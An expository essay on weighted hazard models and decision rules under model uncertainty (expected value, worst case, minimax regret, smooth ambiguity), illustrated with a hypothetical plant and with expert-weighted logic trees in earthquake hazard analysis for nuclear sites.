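# Weighted hazard models for deployment decisions under model uncertainty

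## Hazard models, weights and decision rules

A weighted hazard model scheme is a way of deciding whether to go ahead with something dangerous when experts disagree about how dangerous it is. The decision-maker keeps several scientific models of the danger, gives each a weight, and looks for a course of action that does acceptably well across all of them. Earthquake engineers, insurers, and the bodies that set whaling quotas and duck hunting seasons have each built or considered a version of this scheme. Companies deciding whether to release an advanced AI system face the same kind of decision.

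A *hazard* here is the chance per unit of time that a stated harm occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. The unit of time matters. A hazard of one in a thousand a year comes to about a 4.9 percent chance over fifty years, while one in a million a year comes to 0.005 percent. A hazard estimate also has to specify the harm, because "an accident" and "an accident that kills a person outside the fence" have different hazards at the same site.

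A *hazard model* turns assumptions about a system into a probability or rate of the stated harm. *Model Uncertainty* (Marinacci, 2015), an overview of the decision theory, gives the example of John, a 70-year-old smoker with high cholesterol. He looks up his chance of a heart attack in the next ten years with five medical institutions and gets 25, 25, 27, 50 and 53 percent. Not knowing which figure is right is *model uncertainty*. Even if John learned that 25 percent was right, he would not know whether he was going to have a heart attack. This remaining doubt is the randomness inside a model. Better medical research could settle which figure is right without reducing that randomness.

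A worse possibility is that all five figures are wrong. *Decision-making under model misspecification* (Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate layer of uncertainty, and some schemes reserve a residual weight for it.

A *model weight* is a number that measures how much a model counts in the decision, and the weights over a set of models sum to one. A *procedure* is a rule, fixed in advance, for what to do first and how to respond as evidence comes in. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) uses the formal version from statistics, a function that assigns an action to each possible dataset. For example, "start at half power" is an action, while "start at half power, and go to full power after two years unless a valve has failed" is a procedure. An *acceptance criterion* is the level of performance or risk that a procedure must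 meet before anyone may use it.

### A plant with three models

Three rival models, A, B and C, each give a probability that a hypothetical plant will have a catastrophe in a year of operation. The plant can run in full or in a limited way, and the regulator's limit on that probability is one in ten thousand, or $10^{-4}$.

| Model | Weight | Full operation | Limited operation |
|---|---|---|---|
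| A | 0.6 | $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ |
| B | 0.3 | $10^{-5}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ |
| C | 0.1 | $10^{-3}$ | $5\times10^{-5}$ |

The obvious summary is the *weighted mean hazard*: multiply each model's hazard by its weight and add up. For full operation,

$$0.6\times10^{-6}+0.3\times10^{-5}+0.1\times10^{-3}=1.036\times10^{-4},$$

which is just over the limit, so full operation fails. About 97 percent of that total comes from model C. Models A and B hold nine tenths of the weight and contribute almost nothing to the answer.

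This makes the verdict very sensitive to C's weight. Moving half of that weight to A, so that the weights are 0.65, 0.3 and 0.05, lowers the mean to about $5.4\times10^{-5}$, well below the limit. With B's weight held at 0.3, the mean crosses the limit when C's weight is about 0.096. A panel of experts probably could not distinguish a weight of 0.1 from one of 0.096.

Limited operation, by contrast, stays under the limit whichever of the three models is right, so it can be approved without settling the weights. Its weighted mean is $6.8\times10^{-6}$.

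A regulator can also summarise the three hazards with the weighted median or a higher percentile instead of the mean. The weighted median is the hazard at which the cumulative weight, added from the lowest hazard upwards, reaches one half. For full operation, this is model A's $10^{-6}$. The 85th percentile is B's $10^{-5}$, and the 95th is C's $10^{-3}$. The first two pass, but the third exceeds the limit by a factor of ten. The same plant, with the same models and weights, can therefore pass or fail depending on the statistic, so a criterion of "below one in ten thousand a year" is incomplete unless it names the statistic to be used.

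The 85th percentile does not depend on model C's hazard and would still be $10^{-5}$ even if C implied a certain catastrophe within the year. The mean does depend on C's hazard, but three models with widely different hazards can give the same mean as three with identical hazards.

### What a weight can mean

So a great deal hangs on the 0.1 for model C, and people who write down such numbers mean quite different things by them.

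In the textbook meaning, a weight is a degree of belief. A person who gives C a weight of 0.1 would take a bet on C at nine to one. Under this meaning, the products of weight and hazard are probabilities, and the weighted mean is that person's probability of a catastrophe. But nobody can settle the bet, because no one ever observes which model is true. Marinacci accepts that weights over models generally come only from hypothetical bets, and cites a description of the exercise as an "assisted form of introspection". Bets on observable events would be more reliable evidence, but they may not determine the weights. For example, someone who puts about 0.8973 on A, nothing on B and about 0.1027 on C would bet on a catastrophe in full operation at the same odds as someone who holds the weights in the table. Marinacci's condition for recovering the weights is that no model's probabilities be a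 combination of the others', and three models of a single yes-or-no event cannot meet it.

If all the models may be wrong, the weight on C can hardly be the probability that C is the true model. Ghirri and colleagues suggest reading it as the belief that C is the best available approximation to the truth. This seems reasonable, but multiplying a one in ten chance that C is the best approximation by C's hazard no longer strictly gives a probability of harm. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, traces this worry in economics to the early 1940s, when Trygve Haavelmo struggled to formalise how the fact that models at most approximate reality should affect decisions.

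A weight can instead record past predictive skill. Modellers test each model on events that were not used to fit it and give more weight to the models that did better. This works where the events are common. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, point out that the weights then depend on the scoring rule, that experts disagree about which rule to use, and that the popular Brier score (the squared gap between the forecast and what happened) is nearly useless for comparing forecasts of very improbable events. In the plant example, the Brier scores of models A and C differ by about one part in a million after one quiet year of full operation. Updating by Bayes' rule does not help much either, since a hundred years of full operation without a catastrophe would lower C's weight only from 0.1 to about 0.091. For rare harms, modellers have to base skill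 weights on more frequent events that the models also predict, such as near misses or component failures, and then argue that skill at predicting those events carries over to the rare harms.

The third possibility is that the weight is a share of expert support. A weight of 0.1 on C could mean that one expert in ten backs it, or that ten experts each divided their confidence among the models and gave C an average of 0.1. Earthquake engineers do roughly this with logic trees, which are diagrams of alternatives with an expert weight on each branch. The share depends on which experts were asked. If nine of the ten trained under the same two teachers, the 0.9 on the other models is much weaker evidence than it looks.

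A weight can also be a policy choice. A regulator might require that any mechanism of catastrophe that nobody has ruled out be given a weight of at least 0.1. The rule is legitimate, but evidence cannot show that the weight is too high or too low, because it is not an estimate. The weighted mean is then an index rather than a probability. If the limit of $10^{-4}$ was originally set as a tolerable *probability* of catastrophe, comparing the index with it needs a separate justification, which people seldom give.

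The practical test of what a weight means is what would change it. If a physicist finds a flaw in the argument for model C, a weight that expresses a degree of belief should fall immediately. A weight based on predictive skill should not change until new data arrive. A weight based on the share of experts who favor the model should fall as experts read about the flaw, and the weight of one tenth set by the regulator should not change until the regulator meets again.

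### Expected value, worst case and regret

An acceptance criterion does not account for the benefits of operating the plant. Suppose full operation is worth 100 a year, limited operation 70 and no operation 0, and a catastrophe is a loss of one million in the same units. Under each model, the net value of an option is its benefit minus one million times its hazard. For example, full operation under model C has a net value of 100 − 1,000 = −900.

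| Option | Under A | Under B | Under C | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99 | 90 | −900 | −3.6 | −900 | 920 |
| Limited | 69.5 | 65 | 20 | 63.2 | 20 | 29.5 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 |

The expected value rule weights the three columns by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and selects the option with the highest sum. Limited operation scores by far the highest, at 63.2. Full operation scores slightly lower than closing the plant.

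The worst-case rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald set out in 1950, selects the option whose lowest entry is highest. This is again limited operation, whose lowest entry is 20. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler derived a form of the rule from axioms in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. A person whose preferences satisfy these axioms, which include an aversion to uncertainty, behaves as if she held a set of probability distributions and judged every option by its lowest expected utility in that set. For the plant, each option's lowest value is the same whether the set contains just the three models or all mixtures of them too, since the value of a mixture always lies between the values of its parts.

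Minimax regret compares each entry with the best entry under the same model. If C is right, the best choice is limited operation at 20, so full operation at −900 has a regret of 920. If A is right, the best choice is full operation at 99, and limited operation has a regret of 29.5. The option with the smallest maximum regret is again limited operation. Economists mostly associate the rule with Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), though Blesch and Eisenhauer credit it to Jürg Niehans in 1948.

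All three rules favour limited operation here, because it gives up little if the danger is small and avoids a large loss if the danger is large. Nobody therefore has to decide which rule is correct. With B's weight fixed at 0.3, the rules disagree once C's weight falls below about 3 percent, because full operation then has the higher expected value. (Full operation gains 29.5 over limited operation under A and 25 under B, and loses 920 under C, so the two break even when C's weight is 2.96 percent.) The worst-case rule and minimax regret do not use the weights, so they would still favour limited operation if C's weight were one in a billion.

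Between 3 and 9.6 percent, full operation satisfies the regulator's limit on the mean, but limited operation still has the higher expected value.

If the weights are guesses, a rule that ignores them is appealing, but its decision still depends on which models are on the list. As Marinacci puts it, weights under the worst-case rule only sort models into "in" and "out". A listed model that hardly anyone believes therefore has the same power over the decision as one that everyone believes. At the plant, anybody who gets a fourth model onto the list with a hazard above $7\times10^{-5}$ for limited operation can force it to close. The argument about weights becomes an argument about which models to admit, and each model must be either admitted or left out.

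Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. Suppose an engineer proposes an expanded mode of operation with a benefit of 1,101 and hazards of $10^{-6}$, $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$ under A, B and C. Its expected value is about −200, and its regret is 8,919 if C is right. But it would earn 1,100 if A is right, which raises the regret of every other option in that case. The largest regret is now 1,030.5 for limited operation and 1,001 for full operation, so the rule switches to full operation. Expected value and the worst-case rule still rank limited above full.

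The rules can also rank procedures differently when no catastrophe is at stake. Blesch and Eisenhauer describe an urn with an unknown share of black balls. A player draws fifty balls, with replacement, guesses the share, and earns one minus the squared error. The player can announce the share in the sample or move that figure a tenth of the way towards one half. The adjusted guess does better when the true share is middling and worse when it is close to zero or one. Expected value, with equal weight on every possible share, favours the unadjusted guess, while the worst-case rule and minimax regret both favour the adjusted one. A robust procedure does worse in the cases where robustness turns out to be unnecessary, so the decision-maker has to choose how much robustness to seek.

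### Between the mean and the worst case

Expected value treats disagreement among models as if it were one more throw of the dice, and the worst-case rule treats it as a threat. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule with a dial that runs between them. Write $w_i$ for the weight of model $i$ and $U_i(a)$ for the expected utility of option $a$ if model $i$ is right. The value of the option is

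$$V(a)=\sum_i w_i\,\varphi\big(U_i(a)\big),$$

where $\varphi$ is an increasing function. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, this ranks options exactly as expected value does. If $\varphi$ bends downwards, a loss under one model lowers $V$ by more than an equal gain under an equally weighted model raises it, and the option with the steadier results across models moves up.

In their 2002 working paper of the same title they derive a convenient form of $\varphi$. If adding the same amount of utility to every option never changes a person's caution about models, then $\varphi$ is either a straight line or an exponential, $\varphi(x)=-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha x}$. For a cautious person $\alpha$ is positive, and one can turn $V$ back into ordinary units:

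$$-\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\sum_i w_i\,e^{-\alpha U_i(a)}.$$

This approaches the expected value as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, and the value under the least favourable model with nonzero weight as $\alpha$ grows without limit.

The plant with its original weights is a poor test because limited operation is the best option under both expected value and the worst-case rule. Weights of 0.69, 0.3 and 0.01 make a better test because the two rules then disagree.

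| $\alpha$ | Full operation | Limited operation |
|---|---|---|
| towards 0 (expected value) | 86.3 | 67.7 |
| 0.001 | 79.3 | 67.6 |
| 0.002 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| 0.01 | −439.9 | 67.5 |
| without limit (worst case) | −900 | 20 |

The choice switches at an $\alpha$ of about 0.0019. Below that, the extra 30 of benefit is worth the risk from a one percent weight on C. The value of limited operation hardly changes over most of the table, because its results are similar under all three models.

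The argument for a curved $\varphi$ rests on the intuition that the evidence behind a probability matters as well as its value. Marinacci compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of many tosses with an untested coin from a stranger's pocket. The probability of heads is one half for both, but many people would rather bet on the tested coin, and urn experiments following Daniel Ellsberg's of 1961 have repeatedly found the same preference. In the plant example, with the original weights, the expected value of full operation is −3.6 whether three models disagree around a mean hazard of $1.036\times10^{-4}$ or every expert agrees on that figure. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, full operation is still worth −3.6 if the experts agree, but −61.6 if the models disagree.

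The structural engineer Armen Der Kiureghian, whom Marinacci quotes, argued that the two cases should not differ. He granted that engineers would expect to prefer the design whose failure probability is better known, but concluded from the standard theory that "aversion to uncertainty in failure probability is not logical". Marinacci replies that this conclusion follows only if one already assumes the same attitude to randomness within a model and to uncertainty about which model is correct. His reply is correct, but it shows only that the aversion is coherent, not that a regulator ought to have it.

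One also needs a way to determine $\alpha$. Marinacci suggests that $\varphi$ is a trait of the person, so one can measure it with bets on urns in a laboratory and apply it to other problems. But a trait measured with one-euro bets may not carry over to a catastrophe that costs a million, and in a public decision it is unclear whose trait to measure.

### Counting caution twice

The smooth rule lets the decision-maker adjust her caution, but its main attraction may be that it separates her beliefs from her attitude to uncertainty. The weights $w_i$ represent her beliefs, and $\varphi$ represents her attitude. Denti and Pomatto (2022) later gave the rule a different set of axioms and showed that, in principle, one can recover its components uniquely from a person's choices. The worst-case rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler does not separate beliefs from attitude. Klibanoff and colleagues object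 that if one person uses a larger set of distributions than another, an observer cannot tell whether the larger set reflects poorer information, greater caution, or both.

Several people contribute to a real decision, and each can add caution, whether through the models (by choosing the higher of two defensible hazards), the weights, the decision rule or the acceptance criterion. Suppose that, without added caution, C has a weight of 0.05 and A has 0.65, so that the mean for full operation is $5.4\times10^{-5}$, a little over half the limit. The modellers double C's hazard to err on the high side. The panel that sets the weights is alarmed by C and raises its weight to 0.1, at A's expense. The regulator has heard that the models are uncertain and halves the limit to $5\times10^{-5}$. The mean is now $2.04\times10^{-4}$, about four times the new limit. No one applied more than a factor of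 two, but together they made the test about 7.6 times stricter. Each may have been responding to the same uncertainty about C.

Padding hazard estimates goes wrong fastest when combined with the worst-case rule. If we keep the original weights and double only C's hazards, the expected value of limited operation falls from 63.2 to 58.2, which is still the highest of the options. But its worst case falls from 20 to −30, below the 0 of a closed plant, so closing becomes the best choice under the worst-case rule. Limited operation remains the best choice under minimax regret. A modeller who pads an estimate "to be safe" probably does not know that someone will later base the decision on that estimate alone.

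It is just as easy to make the opposite error, where each person may leave out the safety margin because they assume someone else has included one. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg report that insurers who distrust an average of hurricane models sometimes multiply it by a factor above one, and that managers at some distance from the modelling choose the factor without any principled method. Nobody can tell from the resulting number alone whether the margin was left out, applied once or applied twice.

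None of this means that caution belongs in one place only. Two margins are fine if they answer two different doubts. The criterion that Ghirri and colleagues apply to climate policy has one parameter for the fear that every model is a bit wrong and another for doubt about the weights. The first works as follows. For each model $q$, the decision-maker considers every other probability distribution $p$ and takes the lowest value of

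$$\text{expected utility under } p+\frac{1}{\lambda}R(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $R$, the relative entropy, measures how far $p$ lies from the model and $\lambda$ is the strength of the fear. Distributions far from the model carry a large penalty, so they matter only if they are very bad.

For a rare catastrophe with a loss of $L$, this is roughly equivalent to multiplying every hazard in the original calculation by $(e^{\lambda L}-1)/(\lambda L)$. When $\lambda L$ equals one, the multiplier is 1.72. With the original weights and no further caution, limited operation is then worth 58.3 instead of 63.2 and remains the best choice. If the decision-maker also distrusts the weights as much as possible, so that only the worst model counts, limited operation is worth −15.9 and the plant should close. That may well be too cautious, but anyone who thinks so can see which of the two settings to dispute.

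## Earthquake design: averaging many models with expert weights

Engineers who design a nuclear power plant need to know how strongly the ground at the site may shake. Strong earthquakes are rare in most places and the records usually cover only a few centuries, so seismologists often disagree widely about the answer. Engineers therefore keep the rival models, have experts weight them, and design to a summary of the result, usually the weighted mean hazard.

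The calculation is called probabilistic seismic hazard analysis. Its main product is a *hazard curve*, which gives the average number of times a year that shaking at the site will exceed each level. A common measure of shaking is peak ground acceleration, in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. A complete model has two parts. A *source model* specifies where earthquakes start and how often each magnitude occurs. A *ground-motion model* gives the shaking at the site from an earthquake of a given magnitude and distance, including the random scatter from one earthquake to the next. For each level of shaking, the analyst multiplies the annual rate of every possible earthquake by the chance that it shakes the site harder than that level, then adds up the products.

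Experts disagree about both parts. In *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Zanetti (2023) gives the example of the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which the number of earthquakes of magnitude $m$ in an area is $10^{a-bm}$. Some studies find that the law fails close to faults, so an analyst who does not know whether the area has an active fault may want a fault-based model as well. Analysts who accept the law may still disagree about whether $b$ is 0.9, 1 or 1.1. If two of them agree on the number of magnitude 4 earthquakes, the one who chooses 0.9 expects about four times as many magnitude 7 earthquakes as the one who chooses 1.1.

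### A logic tree with four paths

Kulkarni, Youngs and Coppersmith proposed in 1984 arranging these choices in a logic tree. Each node is a modelling choice, and the weights on the branches leaving it sum to one. A path that takes one branch at every node is a complete hazard model, and its weight is the product of its branch weights.

Suppose that experts assessing a hypothetical site give a weight of 0.6 to a source model with earthquakes scattered over the region and 0.4 to one with an active fault nearby. They also give 0.7 to a ground-motion model that predicts weak shaking and 0.3 to one that predicts shaking twice as strong. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that doubling the level of shaking divides its frequency by four for every combination of models.

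| Path | Weight | Annual frequency above 0.2 g | Shaking with a 10,000-year return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered, weak | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | $0.25\times10^{-4}$ | 0.1 g |
| Scattered, strong | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | $1\times10^{-4}$ | 0.2 g |
| Fault, weak | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | $2.25\times10^{-4}$ | 0.3 g |
| Fault, strong | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | $9\times10^{-4}$ | 0.6 g |

The weighted mean frequency of shaking above 0.2 g is

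$$(0.42\times0.25+0.18\times1+0.28\times2.25+0.12\times9)\times10^{-4}\approx2.0\times10^{-4},$$

or about once in 5,000 years. The last path has an eighth of the weight and contributes more than half of the total.

To get a design level, the engineer chooses a frequency and finds the corresponding level of shaking. At one in 10,000 a year, the weighted mean hazard gives 0.28 g. The weighted median of the four paths is 0.2 g, and the 84th percentile, another common choice, is 0.3 g.

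Building codes often express the frequency as a chance over the life of a building, such as 10 percent in 50 years, which corresponds to a return period of 475 years. If strong shaking occurs at random at a constant average rate of once in $T$ years, the chance of none in 50 years is $e^{-50/T}$. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives

$$T=\frac{50}{-\ln 0.9}\approx475.$$

A 10 percent chance of at least one event in 50 years corresponds to a return period of about 475 years, which is 50 divided by the average number of events in that time, 0.105. Dividing by the 0.1 chance instead would give 500, but the average is slightly higher than 0.1 because some 50-year periods have more than one event. By the same formula, a 2 percent chance in 50 years corresponds to a return period of 2,475 years.

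### Whose weights?

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the US power industry, each assessed the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. The engineer C. Allin Cornell compared the two studies in 1992. Their median hazard curves were broadly similar, but Livermore's results varied more widely around the median and its mean hazard was much higher.

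The two organisations' sponsors needed a way to avoid such surprises, so the US nuclear regulator, the Department of Energy and the Institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that studies disagreed mainly because of how analysts had gathered and combined expert judgments, and less because of the science.

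The committee's summary a year later, *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), describes an expert who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Modified Mercalli scale, would occur throughout the northeastern United States. With equal weights on a panel of five, this view would get a weight of 0.2. The organisers could reduce that weight only by substituting their own judgment for the panel's. The committee solved this by treating the panel as a sample of the wider scientific community. If the panel agrees that only one specialist in a hundred would hold the view, its weight can be 0.01.

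The weights therefore measure expert support, but in a community that nobody can poll, because the committee wanted the views that scientists *would* hold if they had all seen the same data and taken part in the same discussions. To estimate these views, it separated several roles that earlier studies had mixed up. A *proponent* argues for a particular model, while an *evaluator* considers all the models and judges how credible each is. A *resource expert* contributes specialised knowledge, such as a geologist's map of the local faults. An *integrator* combines all this into a single set of weights and takes responsibility for it.

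The committee defined four levels of study. At Level 1 the integrator works mainly from the literature, at Level 2 she also contacts the people behind the models, and at Level 3 she brings them together to debate. Level 4 adds a panel of evaluators, who give their own assessments and then estimate the distribution of views in the community.

The committee also distinguished four things that experts might mean by consensus:

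1. They all believe the same model or the same value of a parameter.
2. They all believe the same probability distribution.
3. They agree that a combined distribution represents the panel.
4. They agree that a combined distribution represents the scientific community.

The committee aimed for experts to agree on how divided their field is, which they can often do even when they disagree about earthquakes. This seems a sensible target for a public decision, but it does not make the models more accurate, and the field could be wrong even if it were united.

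The committee considers equal weights appropriate for the evaluators (though not for the models) if the evaluators are equally credible and informed, and either independent or about equally dependent on each other. Since evaluators are rarely independent, the committee tried to give them as much shared data and reasoning as possible, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

### From the spread of the models to a design level

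In *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026) examined how much disagreement such studies contain. They collected thirty published studies of individual sites in Europe, North America, Brazil, South Africa and Japan. All but one were for nuclear facilities, and the other was for an offshore oil platform. Fourteen of the thirty followed the committee's guidelines. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared results for return periods of 475, 2,475, 10,000 and 100,000 years and for three measures of shaking: peak ground acceleration, and the response of simple structures that sway with a period of 0.2 or 1 second.

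The paper compared four measures of uncertainty and preferred $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the shaking level across the weighted models at a fixed return period. A $\sigma$ of 0.45 means that the 84th percentile is $e^{0.45}$, or about 1.6, times the median. Most of the studies had a $\sigma$ between 0.3 and 0.6.

The 1994 Livermore study of Vogtle, a nuclear plant in Georgia, was the clearest exception. At a return period of 10,000 years, its $\sigma$ was about 0.9 for peak ground acceleration and 1.2 for the other two measures. To see what this does to a design, suppose that the shaking levels follow a lognormal distribution across the models and that the frequency on every path falls as the shaking level to the power $k$. An engineer who designs to the mean hazard then needs

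$$\text{median shaking}\times e^{k\sigma^2/2}.$$

The table uses a $k$ of 2, as in the small tree. In the thirty studies, $k$ lies between 1.5 and 3.5.

| $\sigma$ | Example | Mean hazard design ÷ median | 84th percentile ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Krško, Slovenia (peak acceleration) | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 0.45 | Middle of the usual range | 1.22 | 1.57 |
| 0.9 | Vogtle, 1994 (peak acceleration) | 2.25 | 2.46 |
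| 1.2 | Vogtle, 1994 (0.2 and 1 second) | 4.22 | 3.32 |

If the median peak acceleration were 0.2 g, an engineer who designed to the mean would need about 0.24 g with an ordinary spread and 0.45 g with Vogtle's. The median is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how far apart the weighted models are. Cornell's remedy in 1992 was to multiply the median from a study with a doubtful spread by the ratio of mean to median from better constrained studies. This gives a more ordinary answer, but it assumes that the site is about as uncertain as the sites in those studies.

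A more careful study can also find more uncertainty. At Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, $\sigma$ for the 1-second measure at 10,000 years rose from about 0.2 in a preliminary study to about 0.5 in the Level 4 study that followed. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas attribute the increase to a fuller treatment of what the experts did not know. Under the formula above, the higher $\sigma$ would raise the mean-based design by about 23 percent even if the median stayed the same. At most sites with repeated studies, however, the later study had a smaller spread.

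The committee's process made little difference to the amount of uncertainty. The Level 3 studies had a slightly higher average $\sigma$ than studies outside the guidelines, and varied less from one study to another, particularly for the 1-second measure. This is weak evidence about the process, because regulators also impose strict requirements on studies outside the guidelines, and some of those studies use parts of the method.

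Sites in geologically stable regions had more uncertainty than sites in active ones, as expected, because there are fewer earthquakes to learn from. But $\sigma$ hardly changed with the return period, although the authors had expected it to grow for rarer shaking. They suggest that the mixture of regions and methods may explain this. The trees may also leave out some of the uncertainty about very rare events. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measures how much models within a study disagree, not how far they are from the truth.

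The paper recommends that every study report its total uncertainty, and it offers its own results as a benchmark. It also warns about anchoring. An analyst who finds a $\sigma$ of 0.8 and lowers it to 0.5 because other studies have 0.5 makes the benchmark look more reliable without learning anything about the site.

### Mean or percentile

In 2005, researchers disagreed in print over whether engineers should use the tree's mean hazard or a percentile. Robin McGuire, Cornell and Gabriel Toro argued that the mean hazard is *the* hazard. They reasoned that if the weights are probabilities, the law of total probability combines them with the frequencies into a single figure, leaving no distribution for a percentile to describe. Roger Musson also argued for the mean in *Against fractiles*, while Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer defended percentiles. Engineers mostly use the mean, which Zanetti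 notes is the easiest to compute and to include in a comparison of expected losses. Those who use a percentile usually choose one around the 85th or 90th.

A good argument for the mean is that percentiles depend on how the analyst classifies the uncertainty. The National Research Council made this point in *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter of its review of the committee's report. In the small tree, suppose a different analyst thinks both ground-motion models are right some of the time, with 70 percent of earthquakes following the weak one and 30 percent the strong one. The choice between them is now part of the randomness within each source model, so the tree has only two paths. Their design levels at 10,000 years are 0.14 g, with a weight of 0.6, and 0.41 g, with a weight of 0.4.

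| Summary | Four paths | Two paths |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.20 g | 0.14 g |
| Mean hazard | 0.28 g | 0.28 g |
| 84th percentile | 0.30 g | 0.41 g |

The overall frequency of shaking is the same in both trees, so the mean does not change. But the median falls by almost a third and the 84th percentile rises by more than a third. The same building could therefore pass or fail a safety rule based on a percentile, depending on a modelling convention.

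A few extreme branches can determine the mean, as model C did at the plant. The 1997 committee itself warned about this and wanted decision-makers to see the full set of weighted results. One of the US maps in OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps* shows the percentile at which the mean falls, so that users can find places where outlying branches dominate. However, the mean can be more cautious than a high percentile. In the Vogtle calculation with a $\sigma$ of 1.2, the mean gives a stronger design than the 84th percentile does.

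Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, object to the mean for a different reason. They imagine two boys with biased coins. Tim's two coins land heads with probability 0.3 and 0.4, and Tom's three with probability 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If someone picks a boy at random before each toss, and then one of his coins, the long-run share of heads is 0.54. But if someone picks one coin at the start and uses it for every toss, the long-run share will be 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8. They argue that a site is like the second case because it has one true frequency of strong shaking. The mean will almost never equal that frequency, so they conclude that seismologists should report the whole distribution.

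They are right about the long-run frequency, but that does not mean an engineer should design to a percentile. Someone betting on a single toss of the unknown coin should still treat the chance of heads as 0.54, and a plant owner who must keep the probability of failure below a limit is in a similar position. The mean is the natural figure to compare with that limit, while the distribution is useful for testing the models and deciding whether more research is worthwhile.

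Designers still have a good reason to build above the level that the mean requires. As the National Academies chapter explains, research may raise the estimated mean after construction, and strengthening a finished plant costs far more than the owner would gain if the estimate fell. The margin should therefore depend on how much the estimate is likely to change during the plant's life. Even a large disagreement does not justify a margin on these grounds if no one expects it to be resolved.

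Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, suggest another option, which is to average the *shaking levels* at a given return period instead of the frequencies. This may be more rational because engineers usually fix the return period first. In the small tree it gives 0.23 g instead of 0.28 g. A criterion based on "the mean" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which quantity to average.

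### Objections to the weights

All these summaries need weights that behave like probabilities, so the branches at each node should be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Bommer and Scherbaum doubt that real branches can meet either condition. For example, many ground-motion models use overlapping data. Suppose the analyst of the small tree gives the two ground-motion models equal weight, then adds a near copy of the weak one and gives all three a third each. The mean frequency of shaking above 0.2 g falls from $2.6\times10^{-4}$ to $2.1\times10^{-4}$, although the analyst has no new evidence. Gaps are harder to notice, because the weights on the listed branches sum to one, leaving none for a fault or a physical process that no one thought of.

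In *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, Musson (2012) replies that the axioms of probability are an obstacle only if a branch represents the claim that its model is true. Frank Scherbaum and Nicolas Kuehn had suggested in 2011 that a weight is the probability that a model is the one that *should be used*. This makes the branches exclusive by definition, since the analyst can ask which single model is best. But as with model C's weight at the plant, the weighted mean is then no longer strictly a probability.

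Marzocchi and colleagues drop the requirement instead. They treat the branches' results as a sample from a wider distribution of reasonable estimates and fit a smooth curve to it, which allows for values between and beyond those in the tree. The analyst has to adjust the weights for models that resemble each other, and the sample has to be unbiased. The curve can fill gaps between known models, but it gives little protection against a mistake they all share.

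A different complaint is that experts cannot supply numbers as precise as the calculation needs. Zanetti considers three replies. The first is that the weights only describe how uncertain the experts feel, so they can be precise even if the data are poor. He answers that evidence too thin for a precise estimate of the hazard is probably also too thin for a precise weight on each model. The second is that the numbers merely stand for vaguer opinions. In many studies, the experts give only qualitative judgments and the organisers convert them into weights. But the choice of number for "fairly likely" is somewhat arbitrary, and it can raise or lower the calculated hazard. The third reply, which he finds most promising, is to give up precision and report a range of probabilities, as in the confidence approach he recommends.

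The experts may not agree on what their weights mean. Budnitz and colleagues describe a study of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which experts distributed weights over five pressures at which the reactor's containment building might fail. According to the study's report, each expert had interpreted the question somewhat differently. A weight of 0.3 on a pressure could mean a 30 percent belief that the building's failure pressure is that one, or a prediction that 30 percent of such failures would happen at that pressure.

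The effect of imprecise weights depends on which quantity the engineer needs. If the experts on the small tree can only place the fault model's weight between 0.3 and 0.5, the mean frequency above 0.2 g ranges from $1.6\times10^{-4}$ to $2.4\times10^{-4}$, but the design level ranges only from 0.25 to 0.31 g. Engineers can often afford to build for 0.31 g without settling the weight, but a yes-or-no decision doesn't allow that kind of compromise.

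STRUCTURE magazine's *myth of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis* calls for physics-based models and a limit on the number of opinions in a study, partly because uncertainty makes protection more expensive. Better physics would help, but leaving out opinions lowers $\sigma$, and therefore the design level, even if the remaining experts know no more than before.

Results at long return periods are also very hard to check. Suppose instruments record shaking at 100 independent sites for 50 years. A model predicts ten or eleven cases of shaking stronger than its 475-year level, which is enough for a rough test. For its 10,000-year level, it predicts an average of only 0.5 cases. Even if the true frequency were three times the model's, there would be a 22 percent chance of recording none.

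Analysts can respond by testing at lower levels of shaking and pooling many sites. Marzocchi and colleagues add that a test should use the full distribution of results, because a test of the mean alone may reject a set of models that includes a good one. In their example, a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time contradicts the mean of 0.54 but matches two of Tom's coins. These tests can expose a poor model, but Beauval et al. (2008) question whether results at low accelerations apply to high ones, even with a ground-motion model valid for both.

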